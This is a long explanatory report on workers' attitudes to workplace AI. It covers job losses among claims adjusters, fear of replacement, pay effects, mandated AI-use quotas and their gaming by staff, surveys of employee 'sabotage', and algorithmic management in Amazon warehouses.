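Job postings for adjusters are down 55% from their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% in the rest of the labour market. Entry-level postings have dropped nearly 50% since early 2024, compared with 15% for all occupations, according to Claims Journal. Carrier Management (2026) reports that postings for senior roles are still about 80% above their 2017 level. The economists at Glassdoor and the jobs site Indeed who compiled these figures think experienced adjusters may be using AI for the formulaic work that beginners used to do.

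The 21% fall in employment that Taylor reports between May 2025 and May 2026 seems to cover only about a sixth of claims adjusters. They are probably people at firms that specialise in adjusting claims, and the figure may not hold for adjusters whom insurers employ directly. Claims Journal puts the past year's loss at 13,100 jobs, which is 21% of about 62,000. Taylor also reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected the profession to lose 18,900 people, or 5%, over a decade, which implies a total of about 378,000 adjusters.

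AI is also not the only possible cause. Claims Journal's *What's Happening in The Claims Profession?* (2025) noted in late October that no hurricane had made landfall in the US that year. Recent disasters had caused large losses but fewer claims, and many of those claims were below customers' deductibles. Insurers were also cutting the cost of handling claims, for example by having field staff take photos and measurements for desk adjusters. The quiet hurricane season fell within the twelve months of the 21% drop and could help explain it. The season explains the continued demand for senior adjusters less well, though an insurer with fewer routine claims might well stop hiring beginners first.

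Lemonade's spokesperson, Paul Staats, told Taylor that AI would affect many jobs, and that automation lets employees focus their care and expertise on the most complex claims. He added that the industry should take Glassdoor's report seriously. State Farm's representative said that better tools would give staff more time to help customers. These replies are plausible for experienced adjusters, but they don't address who corrects the errors or takes the blame. They also offer little to a beginner who would have learned the trade on simple claims. Insurance Business warns that if insurers hire fewer juniors, they could later be short of experienced adjusters when a catastrophe strikes.

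Adjusters were the most negative occupation on Glassdoor's list, so they are a favourable case for the argument. Their case shows that costs can fall on staff as Grudin described, but the pattern may be much weaker in other jobs.

### Fear of losing the job

In February 2026, 18% of US employees thought it very or somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% in organisations that had adopted AI, Kemp reports. A year earlier, the overall share was 15%, according to Carrier Management. Most workers therefore don't expect to lose their job to AI or automation, even where their employer has adopted AI. The higher share in those organisations doesn't prove that adoption causes fear, because employers are more likely to adopt AI where it can do more of the work.

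Familiarity with AI doesn't seem to reassure workers. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis analysed four waves of Gallup surveys conducted between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, only 3% to 4% of all workers thought it *very* likely that they would lose their job to technology, but the rate among frequent AI users was more than double that among less frequent users. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 percentage points. Frequent users may hold jobs that AI can do more of, though Makridis also suggests that they see what it can do and start to feel expendable.

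Gallup surveyed many of the same people repeatedly, so Makridis could compare workers with themselves. When workers thought they were at least somewhat likely to lose their job, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they did not, their burnout was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and they were 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for other work. The fall in engagement would move a typical worker from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, which is noticeable but not dramatic. The method rules out stable differences between people, such as a gloomy personality, but an event such as a bad financial quarter could still make people both fearful and disengaged.

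A small risk of losing a job can outweigh the benefit of saved time. Suppose an AI assistant saves a payroll clerk an hour a week, her employer lets her keep it as free time, and she values it at $25. Over 48 weeks she gains $1,200. If losing her job would cost her $30,000, the tool would cancel that gain by raising her chance of losing it that year by 4 percentage points. If her employer fills the hour with more work, she has no gain to offset the risk.

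Refusing to use an AI tool might not protect a worker from being laid off. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, reports that in Gallup's data 62% of laid-off workers had not used AI, compared with 50% of employed people. The difference remained after accounting for age, education and industry. People in insecure jobs may have had less opportunity to use AI, so this doesn't show that using it saves anyone's job. But workers who believe that using AI will protect their jobs have a reason both to use a tool often and to resent it.

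Some workers resist AI because they fear it will replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*, cites a survey of 1,005 US workers in which 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason for resisting AI. In a separate survey of office workers, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, and 30% of those said their main motive was fear that AI would take their job. Sabotage in this second survey included putting company information into unapproved AI tools, so some of those who admitted to it may be keen on AI but dislike the approved product.

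Few laid-off workers blame AI for losing their jobs. In a Gallup survey cited by 4 Corner Resources, 1% gave AI or automation as the primary reason and 15% gave restructuring. Employees often can't tell what led to a restructuring, so the true share of layoffs caused by AI or automation could be higher.

The fear looks more reasonable at very large employers. Kemp reports that across organisations of all sizes that had adopted AI, 34% of employees said their employer was hiring and expanding and 23% said it was cutting staff. Where the employer had not adopted AI, the figures were 28% and 16%, a similar gap. But in AI-adopting organisations with at least 10,000 employees, slightly more people reported cuts (33%) than expansion (30%). In organisations of that size without AI, 23% reported cuts and 36% reported expansion.

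Glassdoor reviews fit this pattern. According to Allwork.Space, comments about AI were 51% negative at companies with up to 200 employees and 67% negative at those with more than 10,000. Layoffs are only one possible reason for the difference, since large companies are also more bureaucratic and their staff may be further from whoever chose the tool.

### When layoffs damage the gains

Job cuts may also reduce the productivity gains employers hoped to get from AI. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research by Ma and his colleagues on US public companies over the past five years, which combined millions of employee reviews with financial results and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. After companies announced layoffs due to AI, employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative. Companies whose employees were more positive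 about AI also tended to be more productive.

Ma concludes that using AI to justify layoffs is self-defeating. This is plausible, because frightened employees have little reason to find better ways of using a tool that might replace them. The evidence that layoffs damage sentiment is fairly strong, because the researchers looked at what changed after layoffs were announced. The evidence linking sentiment to productivity is weaker, because employees at a thriving company may be more positive about everything, including its AI.

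Managers' optimism, by contrast, had no significant relationship with productivity. The researchers measured this optimism from what managers said about AI in about 10,000 calls with investors, and found it consistently positive. The result doesn't necessarily mean that managers' views matter less than employees', because optimism can't distinguish productive companies from unproductive ones if nearly every manager sounds optimistic. Managers also have an obvious reason to sound confident in front of investors.

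The average share-price reaction to the layoff announcements was close to zero, though some companies' shares jumped. If investors had expected AI to replace the departing workers at no loss, share prices would probably have risen more on average.

Employees who criticise AI don't seem to be leaving in unusual numbers. Allwork.Space reports that Glassdoor reviewers who criticised it applied for other jobs at about the same rate as those who didn't mention it, while those who praised it were 47% less likely to apply. An employer that watches only its resignation rate could miss the damage to morale.

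### The loss of a hard-won skill

Some workers lose the chance to use their own skills and judgment, a loss that time and pay don't measure. Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland, uses AI weekly for mundane tasks but still makes her own PowerPoint slides. In an interview published by Carrier Management, she said she doesn't need help with them "because it took me time to hone up my skill." Taylor quotes a Glassdoor reviewer who complained of an employer "asking humans not to use their thoughts and brains".

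A worker can value a skill because she enjoys using it and colleagues come to her for help, and because it earns her more money than people who lack it. AI can reduce both kinds of value by letting a newcomer produce similar work. Higher pay would make up for the lost income but would not restore her sense of being good at something. Selenko and colleagues, in a 2022 article that Makridis cites, argue that the effect on workers' identity depends on whether AI complements their skills, replaces their tasks or creates new kinds of work.

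Before Conrad worked in insurance, his house burned down, and he needed somebody to make sure his family was safe. He told Taylor that he would probably have lost his mind if the insurer had just sent someone to take photographs for an AI estimate. An adjuster who takes pride in giving that kind of help may think that automation makes the service worse as well as her own work.

The evidence on pride consists mostly of stories like these. Writers, journalists and designers, who tend to value their craft, were among the groups most critical of AI on Glassdoor. But AI also threatens their incomes, so it isn't clear from their reviews whether they are more bothered by losing the craft or the income. Some of the non-users who told Gallup that they prefer their current way of working may enjoy using their skills. However, Carrier Management reports that about a quarter of non-users with access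 to AI said they had already used it at work and didn't find it helpful, and pride isn't needed to explain why they don't use it.

### Gains for staff

AI benefits many staff as well as managers. *Workers using AI are seeing major benefits* (Revell, 2026) reports that regular users in the American Job Quality Study work faster and find creative solutions, though the benefits are uneven. According to Carrier Management, among people who use AI at least a few times a year, about 70% of leaders and just over half of individual contributors say it has made them more efficient.

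The largest time savings are still concentrated among a few people. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 US adults in summer 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* (2026). A third of workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. But the 9% who reported saving at least eight hours accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Savings rose steeply with education, income and seniority.

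Workers who save time by using AI may not be better off, because their employer may fill that time with more work. EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026) describes a survey of 1,068 US workers with computer-based jobs, in which 46% of AI users said they were expected to handle more work after they started using it. The other 54% did not say this, which suggests that higher demands are common but not inevitable. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, paid for the survey.

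Experiments that compare workers by experience more strongly challenge the idea that AI mainly benefits people at the top. Keum and Wang cite several studies in which AI raised productivity most among less experienced workers, but they also cite studies that link companies' adoption of AI to reduced hiring of junior workers. They suggest that senior people decide whether a junior's faster work leads to more jobs, higher targets or fewer recruits.

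Both sets of studies can be right because they observe different people. An experiment measures how much AI helps junior employees who already have the job. It doesn't include applicants the company no longer hires because its current juniors can do more work. The finding is therefore good news for many employed juniors, but it doesn't show that junior workers gain as a group. Experienced colleagues can also lose if juniors catch up and their own skills command a smaller premium.

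### Pay

In the US, 51% of workers think AI at work will only or mostly benefit business owners and executives, while 6% think most or all of the benefits will go to workers. These figures come from *AI at Work: Gains at the Top, Pressure for Everyone Else* (2026), a survey by the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the pollster Ipsos. Workers with more education were more hopeful about their own jobs. Among college graduates, 46% thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of workers with a high school education.

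Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich, economists at the investment firm Apollo, found some support for the pessimists. They used records of how people use Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to identify the occupations most exposed to AI, then compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations slowed by 6.7 percentage points relative to the others, while employment did not change significantly, Lichtenberg reports. The relative loss was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and the highest-paid quarter had no significant loss. Apollo estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

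The result depends on the assumption that pay in exposed and unexposed occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. It may not have, because the pandemic and the inflation that followed affected occupations differently. The measure of exposure also comes from a single chatbot, and more than half of US occupations are missing. A literature review that Lichtenberg mentions found little evidence of economy-wide wage declines in most datasets.

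Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study found no effect on earnings, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Apollo. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, which would largely miss the effect if AI holds down pay for everyone in an occupation. The two studies also cover different countries and periods, so they don't settle whether AI has cut wages.

Hale (2026), in *Workers don't mind if AI is making their employer more productive*, reported in November that workers were generally willing to use AI as long as they were paid well. This is an important objection to the view that workers reject AI itself. It is less clear what they would count as being paid well. Some may want a share of the gains from AI, while others may just want a good salary, as most people would whether or not they used AI.

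Grudin recommended reducing the extra work that software creates, or rewarding people for doing it. In the calendar example, if the manager's saving brings in at least $80, the company could pay the ten employees the $30 their time is worth and still be at least $50 better off. If a company can't compensate the people a tool makes worse off and still come out ahead, the tool probably isn't worth having. Ma also urges managers to share the gains, mainly by investing in skills and opportunities instead of cutting jobs. Pay works best as compensation for extra work such as checking and correcting, and does much less for an adjuster who expects to lose her job next year.

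### Is it a question of power?

Merchant argues that attitudes to AI are fundamentally about power, since bosses are much less accountable for how they use it. An executive won't lose his job over an error in an AI-written memo, while an accountant is responsible for every figure she submits. This would help explain why accountants, customer-service staff and IT workers are so critical. But data analysts, whose work also depends on accuracy, are among the most positive groups, so responsibility for errors can't be the whole explanation.

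Keum and Wang found that employees who mentioned AI gave their companies lower ratings for leadership, career opportunities, pay and culture, but this link weakened or reversed among senior staff. In companies whose executives had written more about AI over the previous three years, employees below them rated leadership and culture lower. Companies with unhappy employees might be more likely to turn to AI, and Keum and Wang don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

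Senior staff were also much more likely than junior staff to list older forms of automation, such as robots and machines, among the good points of their workplace, but no more likely to list them among the bad ones. This suggests that the divide over AI is partly an old divide over who controls labour-saving technology. The results for outsourcing are less convincing because seniority had almost the same estimated effect on good and bad mentions, although only the effect on good mentions was statistically significant.

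Differences in power at work can't easily explain why young women are so much more critical of AI than young men, since most Generation Z employees of either sex are fairly junior. Allwork.Space reports that occupation and industry explained all of the gap between the sexes in Generation X and about a third of it among millennials, but none of it in Generation Z. Young women may have less influence than young men in the same kind of job, but Glassdoor's data don't measure that.

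It is also hard to separate the effect of power from the effect of who bears the costs and who gains. People who choose a tool can pick one that helps them and leaves the checking to others, which is how Grudin's managers approved the meeting scheduler. Keum and Wang list three separate advantages of seniority: authority over AI, the kind of work people do, and capturing the gains from AI. They say their data can't isolate the effect of each. So Merchant is probably right that power shapes attitudes, but "boils down to" is too strong.

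Rank is also an imperfect measure of power, and even senior people may be unenthusiastic about software that others have decided they should use. Conrad, a claims executive, told Taylor that people in his profession were having AI "shoved down our throats".

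## Compulsory use, quotas and monitoring

An employer can make staff open an AI tool, but it can't make them do real work with it or want to keep it. Suppose an insurer orders everyone to use its new assistant daily. A salesman who types "hello" each morning and then closes the window is complying with the rule. A bookkeeper who has the assistant draft payment reminders is also using it for part of her job. She accepts it only if she would keep using it after the insurer dropped the rule.

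When a company requires its staff to use an AI tool, the number of active users mostly measures compliance, even if it reaches 90% of staff. To find out whether people use the tool for real work, somebody usually has to read what they typed. Acceptance is even harder to observe, because it only shows once people are free to stop using the tool.

### Why people choose a tool, and what an order changes

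The technology acceptance model, from *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989), is the best-known account of why people take up workplace software. In the model, two beliefs shape people's intention to use a system, and that intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is how far they believe the system would improve their work performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take no effort. Ease also makes a system seem more useful, since a tool that takes less effort leaves more time for the job.

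Davis tested his questions on 152 users of four programs. In one study, perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and ease of use at 0.45. In the other, the correlations with how much people expected to use a program in future were 0.85 and 0.59. People will evidently put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but they won't use one that doesn't just because it's easy.

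The model assumes that people's own intentions lead them to use a system, and an order to use it weakens that link. A nurse who thinks a system is useless will still use it if she can't record a dose any other way. Her stated intention to use it also becomes hard to interpret, because she may only want to keep her job. Wade's *Checkbox Adoption* notes that research has found that beliefs relate to use differently when use is mandatory. It also argues that minimal compliance is a rational response from people who had no real involvement in the change.

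Venkatesh and Davis (2000) compared compulsory and voluntary use. They followed 156 workers in four organisations, two of which made a new system compulsory. What workers thought people important to them wanted directly affected their intentions to use the system only where use was compulsory, and this effect had faded by three months after the system arrived. Usefulness mattered in both settings. If the same is true of AI tools, an order should be effective at getting people started, but after a few months their own experience of the tool should matter more.

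### A quota of 200 queries a month

The most detailed evidence on an AI quota comes from Gong and colleagues' study of a medical-device company that operates across China and has about 9,000 workers. On 1 March 2025 the company opened an internal assistant to its sales, research, technical support and administrative staff. It ran on DeepSeek's language models, which the company had adapted to its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. Neither the rollout nor the quota covered production workers, so the study provides no evidence on how a quota would work on a factory floor.

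A salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could use the assistant to get a customer profile and a tailored pitch in about 10 minutes, instead of searching by hand for 40 to 60 minutes. Yet by the end of March only 14.8% of staff had sent it a query.

On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, or nine to ten every working day. Anyone who missed the target once would get a formal warning, and repeat offenders would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay.

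The share of staff who had tried the assistant rose to 46% by the end of April and 59.1% by the end of June. The rule began everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and some of these people would have tried the assistant anyway. But such a large jump in one month is hard to explain without the rule. About 41% of staff had still not sent a query after three months of a compulsory quota.

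To separate use from compliance, the researchers had a language model sort the queries. They counted a query as low quality if it exactly repeated one the same employee had sent that month, or if the model classified it as personal or off-task given the employee's job. The model's classifications agreed closely with those of human raters. Under the 200-query rule, 31% of queries were low quality, and the other 69% were about work and not repeated. Since most employees had sent no queries in March, work-related use almost certainly rose as well.

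It is less certain how much of that 69% helped employees. An employee who needs 40 more queries by Friday can ask for the specifications of a product she has sold for ten years, and the model would classify every one of those questions as work. The researchers couldn't see whether employees used the answers, but the timing of the queries suggests that many employees didn't need them. Each working day accounted for about 3% of the month's queries early in the month and 7% or 8% in the last few days.

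Branches complained that 200 queries took too much time, and in July headquarters cut the target to 100 without having looked at what people were typing. It announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and some branches treated the new number as binding while others waited for written instructions. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July and eight later in the year. The other 15 were still enforcing the old target in December.

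This muddle created the natural experiment. Comparing branches that had switched with those that had not is fair if both groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Their trends were similar beforehand, and neither a branch's staff nor its earlier use of AI predicted when it would switch.

| | Quota of 200 | Quota of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Active users who sent exactly the quota | 12% | 11% |
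| Active users who went more than 10% over it | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

The second row doesn't necessarily mean that people came to like the assistant more. Someone who needed 150 queries a month would have had to make unnecessary ones to reach the old quota, but would comfortably exceed the new one.

The more informative comparison, between branches, shows that lowering the quota cut use by 28.7 queries per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Most of the lost queries were padding, since 26.0 of them were repeated or off-task. Other work-related queries fell by only 2.7, too little to distinguish from no change. The number of queries with the highest score for relevance to work rose by 11.5 per employee.

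After the quota fell, employees who had previously clustered around 200 queries sent fewer work-related queries as well as fewer low-quality ones, which suggests that some of their work-related questions had been padding too. The other employees' total use hardly changed, but they replaced low-quality queries with work-related ones. Even people who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory sent fewer repeated or off-task queries, so the higher quota had evidently led interested employees to game the count too.

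The lower quota also raised monthly sales by about 7% among more than 500 sales staff in eight branches, the only employees for whom the researchers had individual results. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 1% to 14%.

Saved time alone probably can't explain a 7% rise. If each query takes two minutes, a salesperson who sends 100 fewer a month saves three hours and 20 minutes, about 2% of a 160-hour month. The effect would be larger if sales staff rushed to fill the quota just when they were trying to close deals. Gong and colleagues suggest that catching up at the end of the month may have taken time away from selling. They also suggest that people may have used the assistant for better purposes, but they can't separate these explanations.

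The study shows the effect of lowering a quota, but not whether a quota of 100 is better than one of 50 or none. No branch abolished the quota, so nobody knows how many employees would have kept using the assistant by choice.

### Tokens, dashboards and promotions

Other employers count tokens instead of queries. In English, a token is roughly three-quarters of a word. A clerk who asks a precise question and gets a short answer, 150 words in all, uses about 200 tokens. A colleague who pastes in a 30,000-word policy manual uses about 40,000 before the model replies. Under a token quota, the colleague appears to have used AI 200 times as much, though the clerk may have got more out of it. AI companies often charge by the token, so such a quota can in effect reward workers for spending their employer's money. Technology workers call running up the count "tokenmaxxing".

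Workers can game each of these measures. They can repeat a query, paste in a long document to use up tokens, or leave a window open if the employer counts hours on the platform. According to an excerpt on Slashdot, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies work and technology at Stanford University, told the Washington Post in November 2026 that "you can consume a lot of tokens without creating a lot of value."

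Heavy AI use can also take up other people's time. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic conducted 66 interviews at 58 businesses that use its model, Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes one pattern from the interviews, called the "Claude grenade", in which a few heavy users would hand the IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions or have Claude email the whole company. One exasperated colleague announced in a group chat that they would not read the AI emails. Under a token quota, the senders of these messages would rank among the best employees. Interviews can't show how common such messages are, but Anthropic sells Claude and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

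Some employers now tie promotion to AI use. Accenture, a consulting firm, told senior staff that they would have to demonstrate "regular adoption" of AI tools to be promoted, according to Radical Compliance's *The Many Risks of Mandating Employee AI Usage* (2026). Compulsion therefore doesn't always fall on junior staff. In a survey by Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents, 77% of executives said that employees who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership roles, and 60% planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use it. Executives may find these intentions easier to state in a survey than to carry out.

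People can credit a mandate for AI use that came before it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the online-shop software company Shopify, told staff in a memo that reflexive use of AI was now a baseline expectation. State of AI, an anonymous website and a weak source, reports that GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, had reached 80% adoption at Shopify in its first year, when its use was voluntary. Licences for Cursor, another coding tool, rose from 1,500 to more than 3,000 under the same voluntary access, and grew fastest in support and revenue teams. If these figures are right, Shopify's high use doesn't prove that mandates work, because use was already high before the memo.

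Tracking also gives employees a reason to hide how well a tool works. According to Huxiu, one executive in Anthropic's study found that staff didn't want to reveal that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they hoped to spend the time walking their dogs. Their caution is understandable, since only 7% of the AI uses with a clear benefit directly benefited employees, and only 1% gave anyone more rest. More of them helped the company, with 55% raising its output and 19% cutting its costs. Some supervisors also used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask people why they had slowed down.

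Hiding effort seems to trouble workers much less than misrepresenting who they are. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. When interviewees discussed how much labour a piece of work reflected, 82% of their accounts involved creating or allowing uncertainty about it, and under 6% involved avoiding that uncertainty. One software developer let AI do all the work on a project while appearing to lead it. A dashboard might show his employer that he used AI heavily, but not how much of his week it had freed.

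### Early gains and later disengagement

Research by Karunakaran, Roshni Raveendhran of the University of Virginia and Tami Kim of Dartmouth College suggests that mandates can raise productivity at first. Over the medium to long term, employees tend to feel devalued and disengaged, and then find ways to meet the requirement without thinking, according to the Washington Post's summary in Slashdot.

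Stanford HAI's *Want Employees to Embrace AI?* (October 2026) describes interviews with 184 employees at a law firm, an advertising agency and an IT services company. Employees who had to use AI said it had stripped their work of meaning, and they lost interest in learning new skills. One said that "it feels like whatever I learn today will be outdated by next month." That complaint is about the pace of change, and the same person might well have made it about an optional tool.

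The researchers also spent nearly two years observing two divisions of the law firm. The divisions were very similar in size, type of law, pay and promotion, and both had a licence for the same contract-drafting tool, which the researchers call LawBot. In one division, the manager presented it to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. The paralegals used it only for tasks they already did, and said they felt like cogs in a machine. In the other, the manager asked paralegals which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for. They used LawBot 58% more than paralegals in the first division and experimented with it 70% more. They also started using it for legal research and asked to attend strategy meetings.

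The difference can't be attributed to the manager's pitch alone, because the second group also got formal training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned, sessions with the vendor, mentoring and time set aside to explore. With only one division on each side, the difference could even come from one manager being better liked. The comparison also doesn't test compulsion, since it concerns how managers presented and supported the tool.

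Giving one group more interesting work can threaten another. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI at work*, Karunakaran describes a law firm where AI freed paralegals to try legal research and client meetings. Junior attorneys objected that this was their work and didn't want the paralegals in the room. The firm had redesigned the paralegals' role without thinking about the attorneys'. A manager who promises staff better work may therefore need the agreement of people who never use the tool.

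The claim that compulsion wears people down over time is plausible and fits Venkatesh and Davis's finding that social pressure fades. But interviews with people required to use AI can't show how they would have felt if use had been optional. Box-ticking can also start much sooner than Karunakaran's sequence implies. At the medical-device company, more than a quarter of queries were repeated or off-task between March and June, before the first branch lowered its quota.

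### What counts as sabotage

Writer's survey also found that 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer's examples of sabotage are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI, none of which necessarily means that an employee wants AI to fail. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) adds tampering with performance reviews and deliberately producing poor work to make AI look bad.

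The previous year's survey gave a breakdown. In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 31% of 800 employees counted as saboteurs. The most common acts were:

- entering company information into an unapproved AI tool, 27%
- using AI tools that the employer doesn't permit, 20%
- knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it, 16%

Only about one in ten said they had done something closer to what people usually mean by sabotage, such as tampering with performance metrics, deliberately generating poor output, or refusing AI tools or training. If all these percentages are shares of all employees, as the wording suggests, at most 4% of employees counted as saboteurs without having put company information into an unapproved tool.

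In the same survey, 35% of employees paid for AI tools for work because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted. A marketing assistant who uses her own chatbot all day and ignores the company's would appear as a non-user on her employer's dashboard, and Writer could count her as a saboteur.

Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but it counts only 29% as saboteurs. Some employees who did this were therefore not counted, so the 29% figure must depend on something besides the acts themselves, perhaps on whether people recognised their behaviour in the wording of the question.

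Every employee in the sample already used generative AI at work, so the survey left out people who refuse AI altogether and could have missed the most determined opponents. Nor were the respondents all junior staff, since Writer's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) lists half of the "employees" as managers.

According to EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans*, 86% of these employees say they have benefited from AI. If 29% were saboteurs, at least 15% of the employees must belong to both groups, so more than half of the supposed saboteurs said AI had benefited them.

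Their reasons are mixed. Angelo reports that in 2026, besides the 30% who feared for their jobs, 28% cited AI's security risks, 26% cited a badly executed strategy, and 26% cited a loss of creativity or value. In 2025, 28% said that their company's AI tools were poor, and 17% said they didn't like change, the least common reason on the list. This result gives little support to the idea that fatigue drives this behaviour, although disliking change isn't the same as being exhausted by it.

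Unapproved use can still do harm. A claims handler who pastes a customer's medical history into a public chatbot may expose it, even if she means well, and 67% of the executives believed that an unapproved tool had already caused a leak or breach at their company. Employers have good reason to stop this. But the 29% includes both workers who want a better tool and workers who want none, and employers should respond differently to each group.

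### The case for making people try it

If people accept tools they find useful, they need a way to learn which tools are useful. Someone who expects a tool to be bad won't try it, or will try it only where failure doesn't matter, and so won't find out if they're wrong. A temporary mandate could solve this problem.

CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes a test of the idea at a large online education company in China. The company's AI tool suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class. Sales staff used it for only about 20% of these students, mostly those they thought unlikely to sign up. Cao Xinyu and her colleagues divided 171 of the sales staff into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use the tool, another could not use it, and the third could choose.

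The tool converted prospects into customers about as well as the staff did, with much less manual effort. After the three weeks of compulsory use, people who had been made to use the tool continued to use it more than the control group did. The difference was almost 16% and did not shrink over time, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by Jiankun Sun, one of the researchers. Those who had been made to use the tool also became more willing to use it for promising prospects. From a base of 20%, use would rise modestly to about 23% of prospects if the 16% is a relative increase, or to 36% if it means percentage points.

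Cao and her colleagues required staff to use the tool on good and poor prospects alike in order to test it fairly, not to study mandates. Staff whose conversion rates rose most during the mandate used the tool most afterwards, so habit doesn't seem to explain the lasting effect.

This is much better evidence of acceptance than a usage count, because the staff were free to stop. The rule also differed from the 200-query quota in ways that probably matter. Sales staff had to use the tool to choose a teacher for an actual customer, so they couldn't satisfy the rule with meaningless queries. They could see the effect in their own sales, and the rule lasted only three weeks. The medical-device company's employees could meet their quota without using the assistant for any work, and the quota had no end date.

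The result may not apply to a general chatbot, whose benefits are harder to see than a change in conversion rate. Even at the education company, chance may have partly shaped what people concluded about the tool. The tool and the staff performed about equally well on average, so over three weeks some people's sales would have risen and others' fallen by chance. People whose sales rose came to rely on the tool more, while those whose sales fell may have concluded that it didn't work. Cao also warns that resistance may grow if employees feel pressured without understanding why.

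Forcing people to try a tool gives them evidence about how well it works, and that evidence can be unfavorable. Starbucks shops used the stock-counting app for months, and that experience convinced Addison that the app couldn't count stock.

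## AI in shops, hospitals, warehouses and factories

The medical-device company left its production workers out of the AI quota. Someone on an assembly line can't stop to type a question the way a salesperson can between calls. Frontline workers, who must be physically present to do their jobs, seldom have a desk or free time in which to experiment. AI often reaches them as a schedule, a target or an alert that they have to act on, so they can't simply ignore it when it's wrong.

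Chatbots have spread unevenly across occupations. In late 2024 nearly half of US workers in computing and mathematics used generative AI, compared with one in eight in personal services, according to a study cited in *From Exposure to Adoption*. Across 35 European countries, 12% of all workers used it for their jobs that year. *From Exposure to Adoption* notes that these tools require regular computer use, and that people in tightly prescribed jobs have little room to experiment. Its results only partly support this explanation. In occupations where AI could do a lot, people whose own jobs involved analysis and problem-solving were more likely to use it, but whether the work was routine made no clear difference.

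In UKG's 2025 survey, 38% of frontline workers said they used AI in their roles, up from 31% a year earlier. The share was 53% in financial services, 41% in manufacturing, 33% in shops, hotels and restaurants, and 27% in healthcare. Figures like these probably miss much of the AI that affects frontline work, since a nurse might well say she doesn't use AI even if software writes her rota.

### One shift in a warehouse

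*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) studies algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, in Amazon's US warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of warehouse workers for two years and interviewed 16 of the workers, each at a different site. The shift below is invented but follows the rules those workers described. The worker is a picker, who collects items from the shelves for customers' orders.

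| Point in the shift | What the software decides | What the picker can change |
|---|---|---|
| She scans her badge and logs in | It starts to link every scan to her | Nothing, since she can't work without logging in |
| Her scanner shows the next item | Which item she collects, from where and in what order | Officially very little |
| She scans the shelf and the item | It times the gap since her last scan and updates the hourly rate on her screen | How fast she works, but not the target |
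| A conveyor stops and she scans nothing for several minutes | It records "time off task" | She can explain the gap to a manager, who can correct the record or give her a warning |

Amazon workers on the forums said newly hired pickers were expected to pick over 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak season. That allows less than 18 seconds an item, and less than nine at the peak. One worker said breaks counted towards the rate. If so, a picker with a target of 200 has to make up 50 items after a 15-minute break. The same worker said reaching 99.6% of the target could still count as underperforming unless the manager accepted an excuse. The posts date from 2020 and 2021, so Amazon's targets and rules may have changed since.

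The software misses a lot of real work. Workers don't scan anything while training a colleague or clearing away empty containers, so someone has to enter a code to explain the time. Managers decide how to treat the gaps that remain. They may accept one worker's explanation for 20 idle minutes and warn another for the same thing. Some interviewees thought a good relationship with their manager helped keep their records accurate.

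Algorithmic management can therefore leave the human boss in place. In these warehouses, it gave the boss a detailed record and left workers to explain whatever looked bad in it. The workers found their managers less predictable than the software. Cheon and Erickson contrast this with ride-hailing, where drivers felt they had more control over people than over the software.

Workers who helped run a shift soon began to think like managers. One woman said she tried to vary her pickers' days, but when volume was high she would send someone to pick for ten hours and forget even to say hello. Another worker came to see the people in the data as an abstraction. Both knew what the job felt like. If people like them can forget that so quickly, managers at head office who see only hourly rates could easily believe that a system is working well when the staff hate it.

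### Beating the rate

Many of the workers found ways to meet the metrics without working as intended. They rearranged the order of their tasks or scans so that the software registered a faster pace, or used small gaps in the tracking to rest slightly longer. They called these "tricks" and mostly learned them online, because the pace of work and the layout of the workstations left little chance to talk to colleagues.

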